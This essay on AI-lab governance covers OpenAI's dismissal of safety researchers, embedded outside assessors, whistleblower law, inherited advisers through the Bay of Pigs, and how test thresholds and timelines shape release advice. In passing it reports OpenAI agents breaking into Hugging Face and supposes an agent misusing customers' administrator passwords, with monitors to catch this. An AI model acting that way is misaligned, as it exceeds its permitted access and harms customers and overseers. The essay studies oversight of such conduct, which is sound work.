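News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked close to the evidence that release decisions depend on. Wang co-led the company's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Balesni worked on alignment tests. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

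Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They answer a separate accusation against each of them, and all three deny being the source for an article in The Information about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder for people to monitor. They say they had no reason to leak the information, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such designs.

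Korbak's case depends on how he dealt with outside investigators. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation, and he tried to follow those in place at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

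Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to do so, and that her phone mixed the two inboxes. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The letter also mentions rumours about a "shared board-level memo", which the three say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

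OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a note that Financial Express quotes. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

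The two sides agree on little beyond the dismissals themselves, and outsiders can't settle the disputes from the public statements. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes rules that were still being written. OpenAI also refers to a further breach but has not described it, so outsiders can't judge how serious it was or whether it involved all three employees. Its one short statement covers all three, although they describe quite different conduct. Wang has claimed that OpenAI had pushed out other employees under suspicious circumstances before them, and OpenAI's denial covers earlier cases as well.

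The case is better evidence of fear among those who stayed. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers have become afraid to speak and work as they used to. This is second-hand evidence from people with an interest in the claim, though they probably still had friends at the company. The dismissals could plausibly have caused this fear even if OpenAI was right to make them. An engineer who sees three safety researchers lose their jobs, and cannot tell which act was the offence, will avoid anything that resembles what they did. If Balesni's account is accurate, asking one's manager and deleting the sensitive parts is not enough to avoid dismissal. If the undisclosed breach was flagrant, ordinary work with outsiders may never have put anyone's job at risk, but the engineer does not know that. Korbak and colleagues ask in their letter that OpenAI set out how staff may work with outside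 safety organisations, which it could do without discussing the three researchers.

The case cannot show that OpenAI punishes dissent without evidence of how the company treated employees who broke the same rules but had never criticised it. Nor can it show that fear has changed the advice on any release. At about the same time, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, which suggests that warnings could still have an effect. An anonymous staff survey, or a comparison of the number of written objections before and after October, would provide better evidence. Some may also emerge from a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November, which ITPro reported alleges that the company's culture puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety.

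### The assessors OpenAI let in

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict outside auditors. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would take part.

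The new arrangement gives outsiders more time than they had in the summer. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site for their Hugging Face investigation, and further invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

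The terms vary widely between the four. The table draws on two announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on the newsletter thezvi, which quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

| Assessor | Time and scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to and can ask for redactions |
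| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study not yet agreed | Narrower than the survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitors and debugs training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Apollo's rules on conversations bear most directly on staff who are afraid to speak. The assessors must tell OpenAI if an employee it has not approved approaches them, and must do so before any substantive discussion, the US broadcaster NPR reported. Suppose an approved engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for two days. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo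 may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers would learn that something was missing but not what it was.

Transluce negotiated better protection in some respects for its six-week pilot. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it declined. The SSC, a committee of directors, will receive the full report without redactions, and Transluce can take a complaint directly to it. OpenAI's published rules for the SAG describe no such route for the company's own advisers.

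Goodfire is the least convincing of the four as an independent check. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a firm that helps a company debug its training will find it hard to judge the result as an outsider would.

Critics say OpenAI has gone back on Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation is not independent when the company decides much of what outsiders may examine. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched auditors bargain over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's promise.

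OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for assessments of this kind, and it expects closer cooperation over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. The programme may well meet that commitment, but it does not meet Altman's, the only one of the two that would have allowed an assessor to read what employees write to one another.

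Whether the studies can show that technical advice influenced release decisions depends as much on their subject as on their access. As thezvi points out, none of the four will cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They will examine models, tests and monitors, so they could reveal a dangerous fault without revealing whether the SAG had warned of it. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may reveal more about the role of advice, because OpenAI intends to share how evaluation results inform its release decisions.

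Anthropic made the pledge first, and Altman promised to match it. METR has since published a report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, and NPR describes how it alarmed people who fear that AI will soon build its own successors. METR could therefore publish something uncomfortable about Anthropic, but that does not prove that METR's staff could go wherever an employee can. Both companies should be judged on whom the assessors could talk to, what they asked for and did not get, and who could edit the report. Anthropic has one formal advantage, in that its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the people who review its risk reports, while OpenAI itself approves Transluce's team.

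### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a person inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate the problem. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the act. The company may not punish an employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

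The imagined safety lead could report his company if it launched without a step that its own framework required, because the act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that counts in California. It would be harder for him to claim that two misused passwords threatened a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

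If he then lost his job and sued, he would first have to show that his report had contributed to the dismissal. The company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. This burden substantially favors the employee, but only if he has made a protected report, and no such report appears in the October letter or OpenAI's reply. SB 53 does not list outside researchers or journalists among the people an employee may report to. Much of the October dispute concerned contacts outside the company, so the act might not have covered it.

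The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act. It will be more useful to staff in the EU than to those in the United States.

A legal right also protects advisers less if nobody sees it used. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement* sends claims over whistleblowing, retaliation and dismissal to a private arbitrator. The arbitrator can compensate the person who brings a claim, but colleagues may never learn whether the company acted lawfully, and their own fear of retaliation depends on that.

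### Resignation as pressure

An adviser who has failed to persuade the chief executive can still resign. The threat of resignation is strongest before a launch, when the company needs the adviser's knowledge and fears the publicity. But resigning leaves one fewer critic inside the company when it makes later decisions.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said he had left after long disagreement with its leadership (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI formed the SSC later that month. Leike also claimed that the company had not kept its promise to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Altman later reaffirmed the promise.

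The timing suggests that Leike's departure had some effect, though OpenAI may have already planned the committee. The company's concessions were modest. It put Altman on the new committee and repeated an earlier promise, which does not show that it had kept it. Leike's brief public statements had apparently achieved more than years of internal argument, but he was no longer at the company to see what came of them.

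Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up money makes a warning more credible, because it is hard to accuse the person of self-interest, but it does not make the warning more accurate. A board can also do much less with a general warning about AI than with a specific objection to one launch.

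Staff can also apply pressure together without resigning. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed. A company can replace one safety lead in a month, but it would struggle to replace several hundred people at once. However, a petition suits a broad demand better than an imminent release decision, because few of the signatories will have seen the test results.

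A board can learn why its advisers leave, without waiting for a public letter, by interviewing every departing member of the safety staff with no managers present. It can ask which recommendations they made in their last year and what happened to each one.

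## When a leader takes over a predecessor's advisers

Suppose the chief executive in the imagined launch inherited her safety lead when she took over in the spring. Her predecessor had already promised the agent to customers, and she has until Friday to decide how much weight to give the safety lead's objection.

### Why inherited advisers are different

An inherited adviser knows things that are not in the test report. He may remember that the laboratory tried a similar monitor two years ago and that it missed most of what it was supposed to catch. Even a very good new expert could need months to find this out and might not know to ask.

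An adviser inherited from a predecessor may speak more freely than one the new leader picked, because he owes her no favours. But people expect a new leader to make changes, so she could replace him in her first months with little explanation. If he knows this, he may become more careful about what he says than he was under her predecessor.

A new leader's main difficulty is that she can't yet tell how reliable an inherited adviser is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good adviser's warnings prove right 80% of the time and a poor one's 50%, and that she thinks he is equally likely to be either. After one correct warning, she should think it only 62% likely that he is good. Five in a row would raise that to 91%, but a laboratory may launch only a few major models a year. And if she delays a launch because of his warning, she may never learn whether he was right.

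The new leader may also suspect the adviser of loyalty to the old plan. If he designed the agent's safeguards, he could be too confident in them. If he once argued against building the agent at all, his objection on Thursday could be the same argument again.

A new leader can therefore go wrong by deferring to a plan already under way because everyone who understands it seems to support it. She can also go wrong by dismissing the old staff and losing knowledge that nobody can replace before the next launch. She could make both mistakes by keeping the plan and dismissing the people who knew its faults.

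The best evidence on these risks comes from governments, because their archives open after some decades and historians can then compare what advisers wrote with what the leader did. No AI laboratory has yet made that comparison possible.

### What research on presidents has found

In *No Substitute for Experience*, Elizabeth Saunders (2017) compared two American presidents who went to war with Iraq and relied on many of the same advisers. George H. W. Bush, president during the 1991 war, had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. His son George W. Bush, who invaded Iraq in 2003, had almost no foreign policy experience. Dick Cheney and Colin Powell held senior posts under both, so the comparison varies the leader while keeping the advisers roughly constant.

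Saunders argues that a leader's experience matters in three ways. An experienced leader notices what is missing from a briefing, and advisers who expect this check their own work first. Advisers to a novice have more power, because the novice needs their help to make full use of the information they have, and they may study only the options they already favour. A novice is also more likely to sideline dissenters and to receive plans that sound certain.

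At the Pentagon in October 1990, Cheney and Powell reviewed a plan of attack, asked many questions and judged parts of it unwise. When the elder Bush saw it the next day, he and his national security adviser had many more questions and concluded that the forces were not ready. In March 2003 the younger Bush asked General Tommy Franks, the commander of the coming invasion, about postwar plans. Franks answered that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, and hardly anyone asked anything further.

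The experience has to be in the right subject, because expertise transfers poorly between fields. A chief executive who has run a large software company for twenty years could still be a novice at judging whether an AI agent is safe. She can learn, though, as George W. Bush did. By 2007, when he was deciding whether to send more troops to Iraq, he questioned his advisers much harder and overruled some of the most powerful.

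Two wars are a small sample, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them, as Saunders acknowledges. The younger Bush had also appointed his advisers himself, even if many had worked for his father. Harry Truman, whom she discusses only briefly, is a closer example of a leader who inherits a team. When he became president in 1945, nobody had briefed him on Franklin Roosevelt's complex policy towards the Soviet Union. In her account, he relied too heavily on his advisers, and this sped up the confrontation between the two countries.

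A much larger study covers 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which eight presidents discussed foreign policy with their advisers. The study used people's careers and backgrounds, along with old surveys of officials with similar histories, to estimate how hawkish, or ready to use force, each of the 1,134 participants was. For 950 decisions about adversaries, it weighted each adviser by how much he or she had spoken. The expected number of hostile decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish set of advisers as with the least hawkish. The president's own estimated hawkishness had no systematic relationship with the decisions, although eight presidents are too few to settle that question.

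These researchers also tested whether advisers had less effect on experienced presidents, as Saunders' argument might suggest, and found no significant difference. Both results can be right, because Saunders looked at how well a group examined the risks of its plan, while the larger study counted how often decisions were hostile. Advisers may be able to push an experienced leader towards war as easily as an inexperienced one, even if the experienced leader insists on better preparation.

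Neither study could assign advisers to presidents at random. Presidents influence who attends a meeting, and the larger study could only partly correct for this by comparing meetings under the same president and on similar topics. Still, the larger study gives a new chief executive reason to notice who speaks most in meetings. If the head of sales speaks for forty minutes and the safety lead for five, the advisers she inherited may be shaping her decision more than she realises.

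### Kennedy and the plan he inherited

In March 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a CIA proposal to train Cuban exiles as guerrillas against Fidel Castro. By November Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, had turned it into a plan for a small invasion. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) reports that Bissell considered the change an internal matter and did not consult the president about it at the time. John F. Kennedy first heard of the project ten days after winning the November election. He kept Allen Dulles as the CIA's director, partly to show that he could work with Republicans. In the weeks before Kennedy took office, the planners carried on largely unsupervised.

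The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, assessed the plan in February 1961 and said it had "a fair chance of ultimate success" if there was a large popular uprising or further troops were sent. They warned that they knew how well the exiles could fight only from second- and third-hand reports, and asked for an independent inspection. General David Gray, whose committee made the assessment, later said he had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy's staff took it as an endorsement.

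The misunderstanding arose partly from the change of president. Bates and Rosenbloom explain that the Chiefs were still following Eisenhower's rules, under which they gave briefings but did not volunteer opinions on another agency's operation. Kennedy's staff did not understand this restraint. Kennedy kept the people who had devised the plan, but his staff were dismantling Eisenhower's system of boards and committees, which they thought ponderous and which might have examined the plan.

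After the inspection, the officers put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and said the landing would fail without surprise. The Chiefs' next report to Kennedy was still fairly optimistic.

Meanwhile the invasion was becoming harder to stop. Guatemala, where the exiles were training, wanted them gone by the end of April, and the rainy season was coming. Castro would soon have Soviet jets. In March Dulles reminded Kennedy of a "disposal problem": if the United States called off the invasion, it would have to bring home hundreds of armed men who would tell everyone what they had been doing.

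Kennedy thought a landing near the city of Trinidad would be too conspicuous, and within days the CIA found a quieter site at the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs still preferred Trinidad, but the senior civilians seem to have overlooked this. Kennedy then asked for a smaller opening air strike, which Bissell cut from sixteen planes to six, and he called off a second strike on the advice of his secretary of state. He had deferred to the specialists on whether to invade but overruled them on how to do it, even though that was the part he was least able to judge.

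The move to the Bay of Pigs also removed the plan's main protection against failure. At Trinidad, the exiles could have retreated into nearby mountains and become guerrillas, but the new site was surrounded by swamp and eighty miles from those mountains. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, drawn from the official documents, says instead that Kennedy asked about it on 29 March and Bissell told him that the whole force would have to be withdrawn. Yet in April Kennedy was still telling an aide that the men could "melt into the mountains". If the official account is right, he had been given the correct answer but went on believing what he had believed since February.

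Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, wrote memos against the invasion but worried about being seen as a nuisance. Senator William Fulbright, who was not part of the administration, argued against it at a meeting on 4 April. Kennedy then polled his advisers in a way that suggested he wanted a yes or a no, and none voted no. Several later claimed to have had serious doubts.

Much of Kennedy's remaining doubt disappeared on 13 April, when Colonel Jack Hawkins telegraphed that he shared the exiles' confidence. Hawkins had helped prepare them, so his opinion was hardly independent. About 1,400 men landed four days later, and Castro's forces defeated them by 19 April.

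Time describes Kennedy as having deep misgivings but being unwilling to overrule senior intelligence officials so early in his term. If that is right, he was deferring to them rather than agreeing with them. But the State Department summary shows he was also eager to see Castro overthrown and feared the embarrassment of disbanding the exiles, so he might have gone ahead even with less famous advisers.

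Kennedy learned how far he could rely on these advisers only when the invasion failed. The people involved disagreed afterwards about who was to blame. The CIA's inspector general found that officials had misled the White House and should have told the president to halt the operation. The National Security Archive (2026) has posted his report and a rebuttal from Bissell's office. Hawkins blamed the cancelled air strikes. Kennedy considered reorganising the CIA. The CIA's *Reflections of a Cold Warrior*, a review of Bissell's memoir, recounts that Kennedy had seen Bissell as the next director, but Bissell was offered only a lesser post.

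Saunders counts Kennedy among the experienced presidents, so experience in foreign affairs is evidently not enough. Kennedy knew foreign affairs in general but had little basis for judging an amphibious landing or the two men urging it on him.

The Bay of Pigs is an imperfect comparison for a company in several ways. The CIA designed the invasion, ran it and supplied most of the evidence that it would work. In a laboratory, one group usually builds the model and another tests it. Bissell's counterpart would therefore be the head of research or of product, and the safety lead's position is more like General Gray's. A chief executive who concluded from the Bay of Pigs that she should distrust everyone she inherited would wrongly distrust the safety lead.

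A landing also has to happen all at once, whereas the chief executive can release the agent to forty customers, watch it for a month and switch it off if it misbehaves. She therefore has less excuse for treating the decision as all or nothing. Unlike a president, she has to worry that most of her staff could leave for a competitor over a weekend, as nearly happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

### Changes of leader at AI laboratories

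OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. Two days later it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Within five days of his removal, the company agreed to take him back.

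Shear had formal authority over every release but very little in practice, because most of the people he had inherited were threatening to leave. Their letter shows how much power technical staff have when they act together, but they used it to decide who should lead the company and made no recommendation about a particular model. There is no public evidence that either interim chief executive approved or stopped a release on technical advice. OpenAI postponed its GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, until January 2024, but the upheaval is a more likely reason than any warning from staff.

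In April 2023 Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, took charge of the combined group, which included many researchers he had not hired. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist. Giving a former leader an advisory post can keep his knowledge available while making clear who now decides, but whether it did so here is unknown. The combined group released its first Gemini models that December, and no published account shows that advice from former Brain staff changed when or how it released them.

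Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead its AI work in June 2025. He took over a staff that included Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company. Meta lost a great deal of knowledge in a few months, but there is no documented effect of LeCun's departure on a release. His best-known disagreement with the industry is about research, since he doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

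### When the leader stays and the advisers change

Since 2023, the people responsible for assessing catastrophic risk at OpenAI have changed repeatedly, while Altman has stayed in charge except for those few days in November.

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the first head of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks. In July 2024 the company moved him to work on AI reasoning, without a public announcement. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports one unnamed former senior employee's claim that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role there with any real power. The former employee may have had a quarrel with the company.

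Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. Candela left the post in the spring of 2025 and became what he called an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity.

The company also said it had brought all governance together under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. Several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI argued that one-year terms on the SAG balance continuity with fresh perspectives. This is a fair argument, and Agarwal's five years gave her institutional memory that a new recruit would lack. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was also losing people. Of the five senior staff OpenAI had put on it in May 2024, only two were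 still in similar roles less than a year later.

OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired one from Anthropic early the next year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its responsibilities, with different people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

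An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report the next day, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and Constantin conceded that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

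Despite the denial, both sides describe specialists in charge of separate subjects. They disagree on whether those specialists still form a team. For someone judging a release, it matters more whether anyone reads all the evidence together. Jain may well do so, and the SAG is supposed to. If neither did, a cyber specialist might clear an agent assuming it could not improve itself, while a colleague was finding that it could.

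No documented case shows that this turnover changed a release. The reported break-up of the team cannot explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in had happened earlier in July. Earlier changes might have contributed, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. In April 2025, around the time that Candela's move became known, OpenAI released the model GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and the timing alone does not show that a different head would have insisted on a report.

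Turnover makes it harder for advisers to hold a leader to earlier promises. A former employee told Obsolete that safety work at OpenAI was so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised". An adviser who arrived in January does not know that the chief executive agreed last summer to fix a monitor before the next launch. The chief executive may remember, but she has little reason to bring it up.

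### Steps for a handover

No one has tested handover procedures at an AI laboratory, so the evidence for the steps below comes mainly from the Bay of Pigs and OpenAI's turnover. The steps require so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify them.

A new chief executive should treat any launch that her predecessor approved as unapproved until its backers have made the case for it to her. The committee that investigated the Bay of Pigs thought that Eisenhower's government should have cancelled the operation or turned it into a proper military one before handing it over. The backers' case should include the cost of cancelling the launch. If the head of sales estimates the cost of broken contracts during the new chief executive's first month, she can weigh it calmly, which Kennedy could not do when he heard about the disposal problem five weeks before the landing.

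The backers should also list what the launch depends on, and someone should be assigned to check the list whenever the plan changes. For the agent, the list might include a working monitor and a ban on giving customers' administrator passwords to the model. If she decides to launch two weeks earlier to please a customer, the person checking the list has to tell her whether the monitor will be ready. Kennedy needed someone to do this when he moved the landing away from the mountains.

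The new leader should read the evaluators' own report as well as any summary, and ask them for numbers where possible. "About a 30% chance that the agent leaves its task in the first month" is harder to misread than "a fair chance of success", even if the 30% is rough. Before the meeting, she should explicitly ask each adviser, including the junior ones, to tell her in writing whether they would go ahead, because staff may still be following her predecessor's rules about when to speak.

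If the laboratory has kept the safety lead's recommendations from the past three years, the new leader can judge him by comparing them with what happened. She can learn in an afternoon what would otherwise take her several launches. This works best for warnings that her predecessor ignored, since only those had a chance to come true.

The new leader can still replace the adviser, but she would be wise to wait until after the first major launch and to have his successor work beside him for a month or two. Before he leaves, he should list every condition that the company accepted for an earlier release and has not yet met. His successor and the board's safety committee should both have a copy.

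## Getting the evidence ready before the launch date

In the imagined launch, the chief executive decides on Friday and can use only the test results that exist by then. If a proper study of why the agent uses stray passwords needs another month, the safety lead can tell her he is worried but not how worried she should be. His influence on Friday depends partly on dates other people set weeks earlier, such as the start of testing and the launch date the sales team promised customers.

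### From test scores to a recommendation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes how test results reach the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The framework would apply to the imagined agent if the agent were good enough at breaking into computers.

Testers begin with automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The tests measure stand-ins for the real danger. For example, testers can't let the agent attack a real bank, so they might build practice networks and count how many it breaks into. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find ways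 to get better performance from it.

The testers then send the SAG a capabilities report with the scores and anything that affects how to read them. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can recommend a "deep dive". A deep dive may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations, so it can take far longer than the automated tests.

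If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a safeguards report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard and give evidence of how well it works. They also estimate the remaining risk and state the limits of their information. For example, the agent might find an administrator's password in a customer's files and use it to attack the customer's network. Staff could restrict which passwords the agent can reach and use a monitor to stop the agent if it misbehaves. OpenAI suggests that red-teamers test such a monitor by posing as a misbehaving agent and measuring how much of the harmful behaviour the monitor catches.

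OpenAI considers misuse by customers separately from harm that a model causes by itself, which helps the safety lead. His two bad runs might not have led to a SAG review of the agent, but once its hacking ability has led to one, the runs are evidence about whether the safeguards would hold.

Once it has both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Leadership then decides.

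OpenAI asks the SAG to use "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than rely on scores alone. This is sensible because a score just under the threshold means little if the testing software crashed in a tenth of the tasks. But the SAG could also use this freedom to read the evidence hopefully when a launch is close. The standard for safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is not numerical. The SAG also considers what other companies have released, so a monitor that was too weak in March might pass in June because a competitor had meanwhile released an equally dangerous model with no monitor.

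Some of the best evidence is optional at OpenAI. The company promises outside tests of a model's abilities only if it thinks a release warrants them, and then only "when available and feasible". The SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. Both the tests and the opinions become harder to get as the launch approaches.

OpenAI expects that most releases will need few safeguards beyond those it has already tested. Its safety page lists the system card (the public safety report) for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October 2026, as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Reusing evidence can save weeks, but somebody has to check that it still applies. For example, the SAG would learn little about an agent that works alone for a day from tests of a monitor that reads a chatbot's answers.

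### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to decide before testing starts which result would count as dangerous. The imagined agent misused a password in two of 400 runs, or 0.5%. It would pass under a limit of 1% and fail under a limit of 0.1%, so the laboratory's choice of limit determines whether the safety lead or the head of sales would be arguing against the result.

The limit also determines how many runs the testers need. At the usual 95% level of confidence, two failures in 400 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.06% and 1.8%, so the test cannot show whether the agent meets even the 1% limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing that many without failing. A laboratory that allows four days for testing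 may therefore be unable to check a strict limit.

OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities in words. A model has "High" cybersecurity capability if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but experts could disagree about which targets qualify. The biological threshold is firmer in one respect, because it compares the model's help to a novice with a fixed baseline, the tools that existed in 2021. If testers instead compared each model with the best of the previous year, every model might look like a small step while the total danger kept growing.

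The SAG has some influence at this stage because it approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. The head of preparedness had more influence, at least on paper. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI advertised for someone to develop threat models, run the evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a release needs more safeguards. A person who does all four would know the tests well, but would also be judging the results against thresholds they had set themselves. A laboratory could reduce the temptation to adjust a threshold after seeing a score by recording and dating every threshold before testing starts.

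Leadership can also change what the tests are for. OpenAI's first framework scored each model on persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*. The 2025 version removed persuasion and let OpenAI release models with High capability if their safeguards were good enough. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular use. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology feared that companies would drop risks from their rules just as their models came close to posing them.

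One argument for the change was that the risk of persuasion is hard to evaluate before a release, as an outside researcher told Goldman and Kahn (2025). Their article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, does not settle whether the change was right, but it did affect what an adviser could do. Under the first framework, an evaluator with alarming results on persuasion could enter them on the scorecard and possibly delay the model's release. After April 2025, the framework no longer set a threshold for those results.

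Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed limits that the whole industry would share. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each limit. Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, which come from its internal code. A shared limit would still help an adviser, because the company's chief executive could not change it to suit a launch. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

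### Ten days to launch

Now suppose the launch is ten days away. The automated tests take four days, and a study in which experts work with the agent on realistic networks takes 30. As is usual, the laboratory runs the tests first and commissions the study only if the results look worrying.

On day 4 the safety lead has six days left before the launch, and the study would finish on day 34, which is 24 days after it. The table shows what he can still recommend.

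| Recommendation on day 4 | Possible by day 10? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Launch as planned | Yes | The decision rests on automated tests alone |
| Launch to forty customers while the study runs | Yes, if a working monitor already exists | Most customers wait at least 24 days |
| Block the agent's access to stored passwords, then launch | Only if engineers finish in two days, since repeating the tests takes four | Some tasks may stop working |
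| Wait for the study | No | A delay of 24 days |

He still has the authority to ask for more testing, but he would be asking the chief executive to break a promise to customers because of a danger that he cannot yet describe. He is likely to recommend the limited launch, even if he would have preferred to wait. That might be a good choice for a hosted model that the company can switch off, but it would be a poor one if the launch included publishing the model's weights.

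Suppose, with invented figures, that each day of delay costs $1 million and the adviser sees a 10% chance that the study will find a serious fault. He has to ask for a 24-day delay, which would cost $24 million, and nine times in ten the study will find no serious fault. After three such requests he will probably look like an alarmist, even if his 10% estimate was right.

If the study began 20 days before this timetable starts, its result would arrive on launch day. Starting it 25 days before would leave five days to act on the result. The company would pay for the study every time but would lose sales only when the experts found something. The safety lead would not have to request a delay just to find out whether he needed one.

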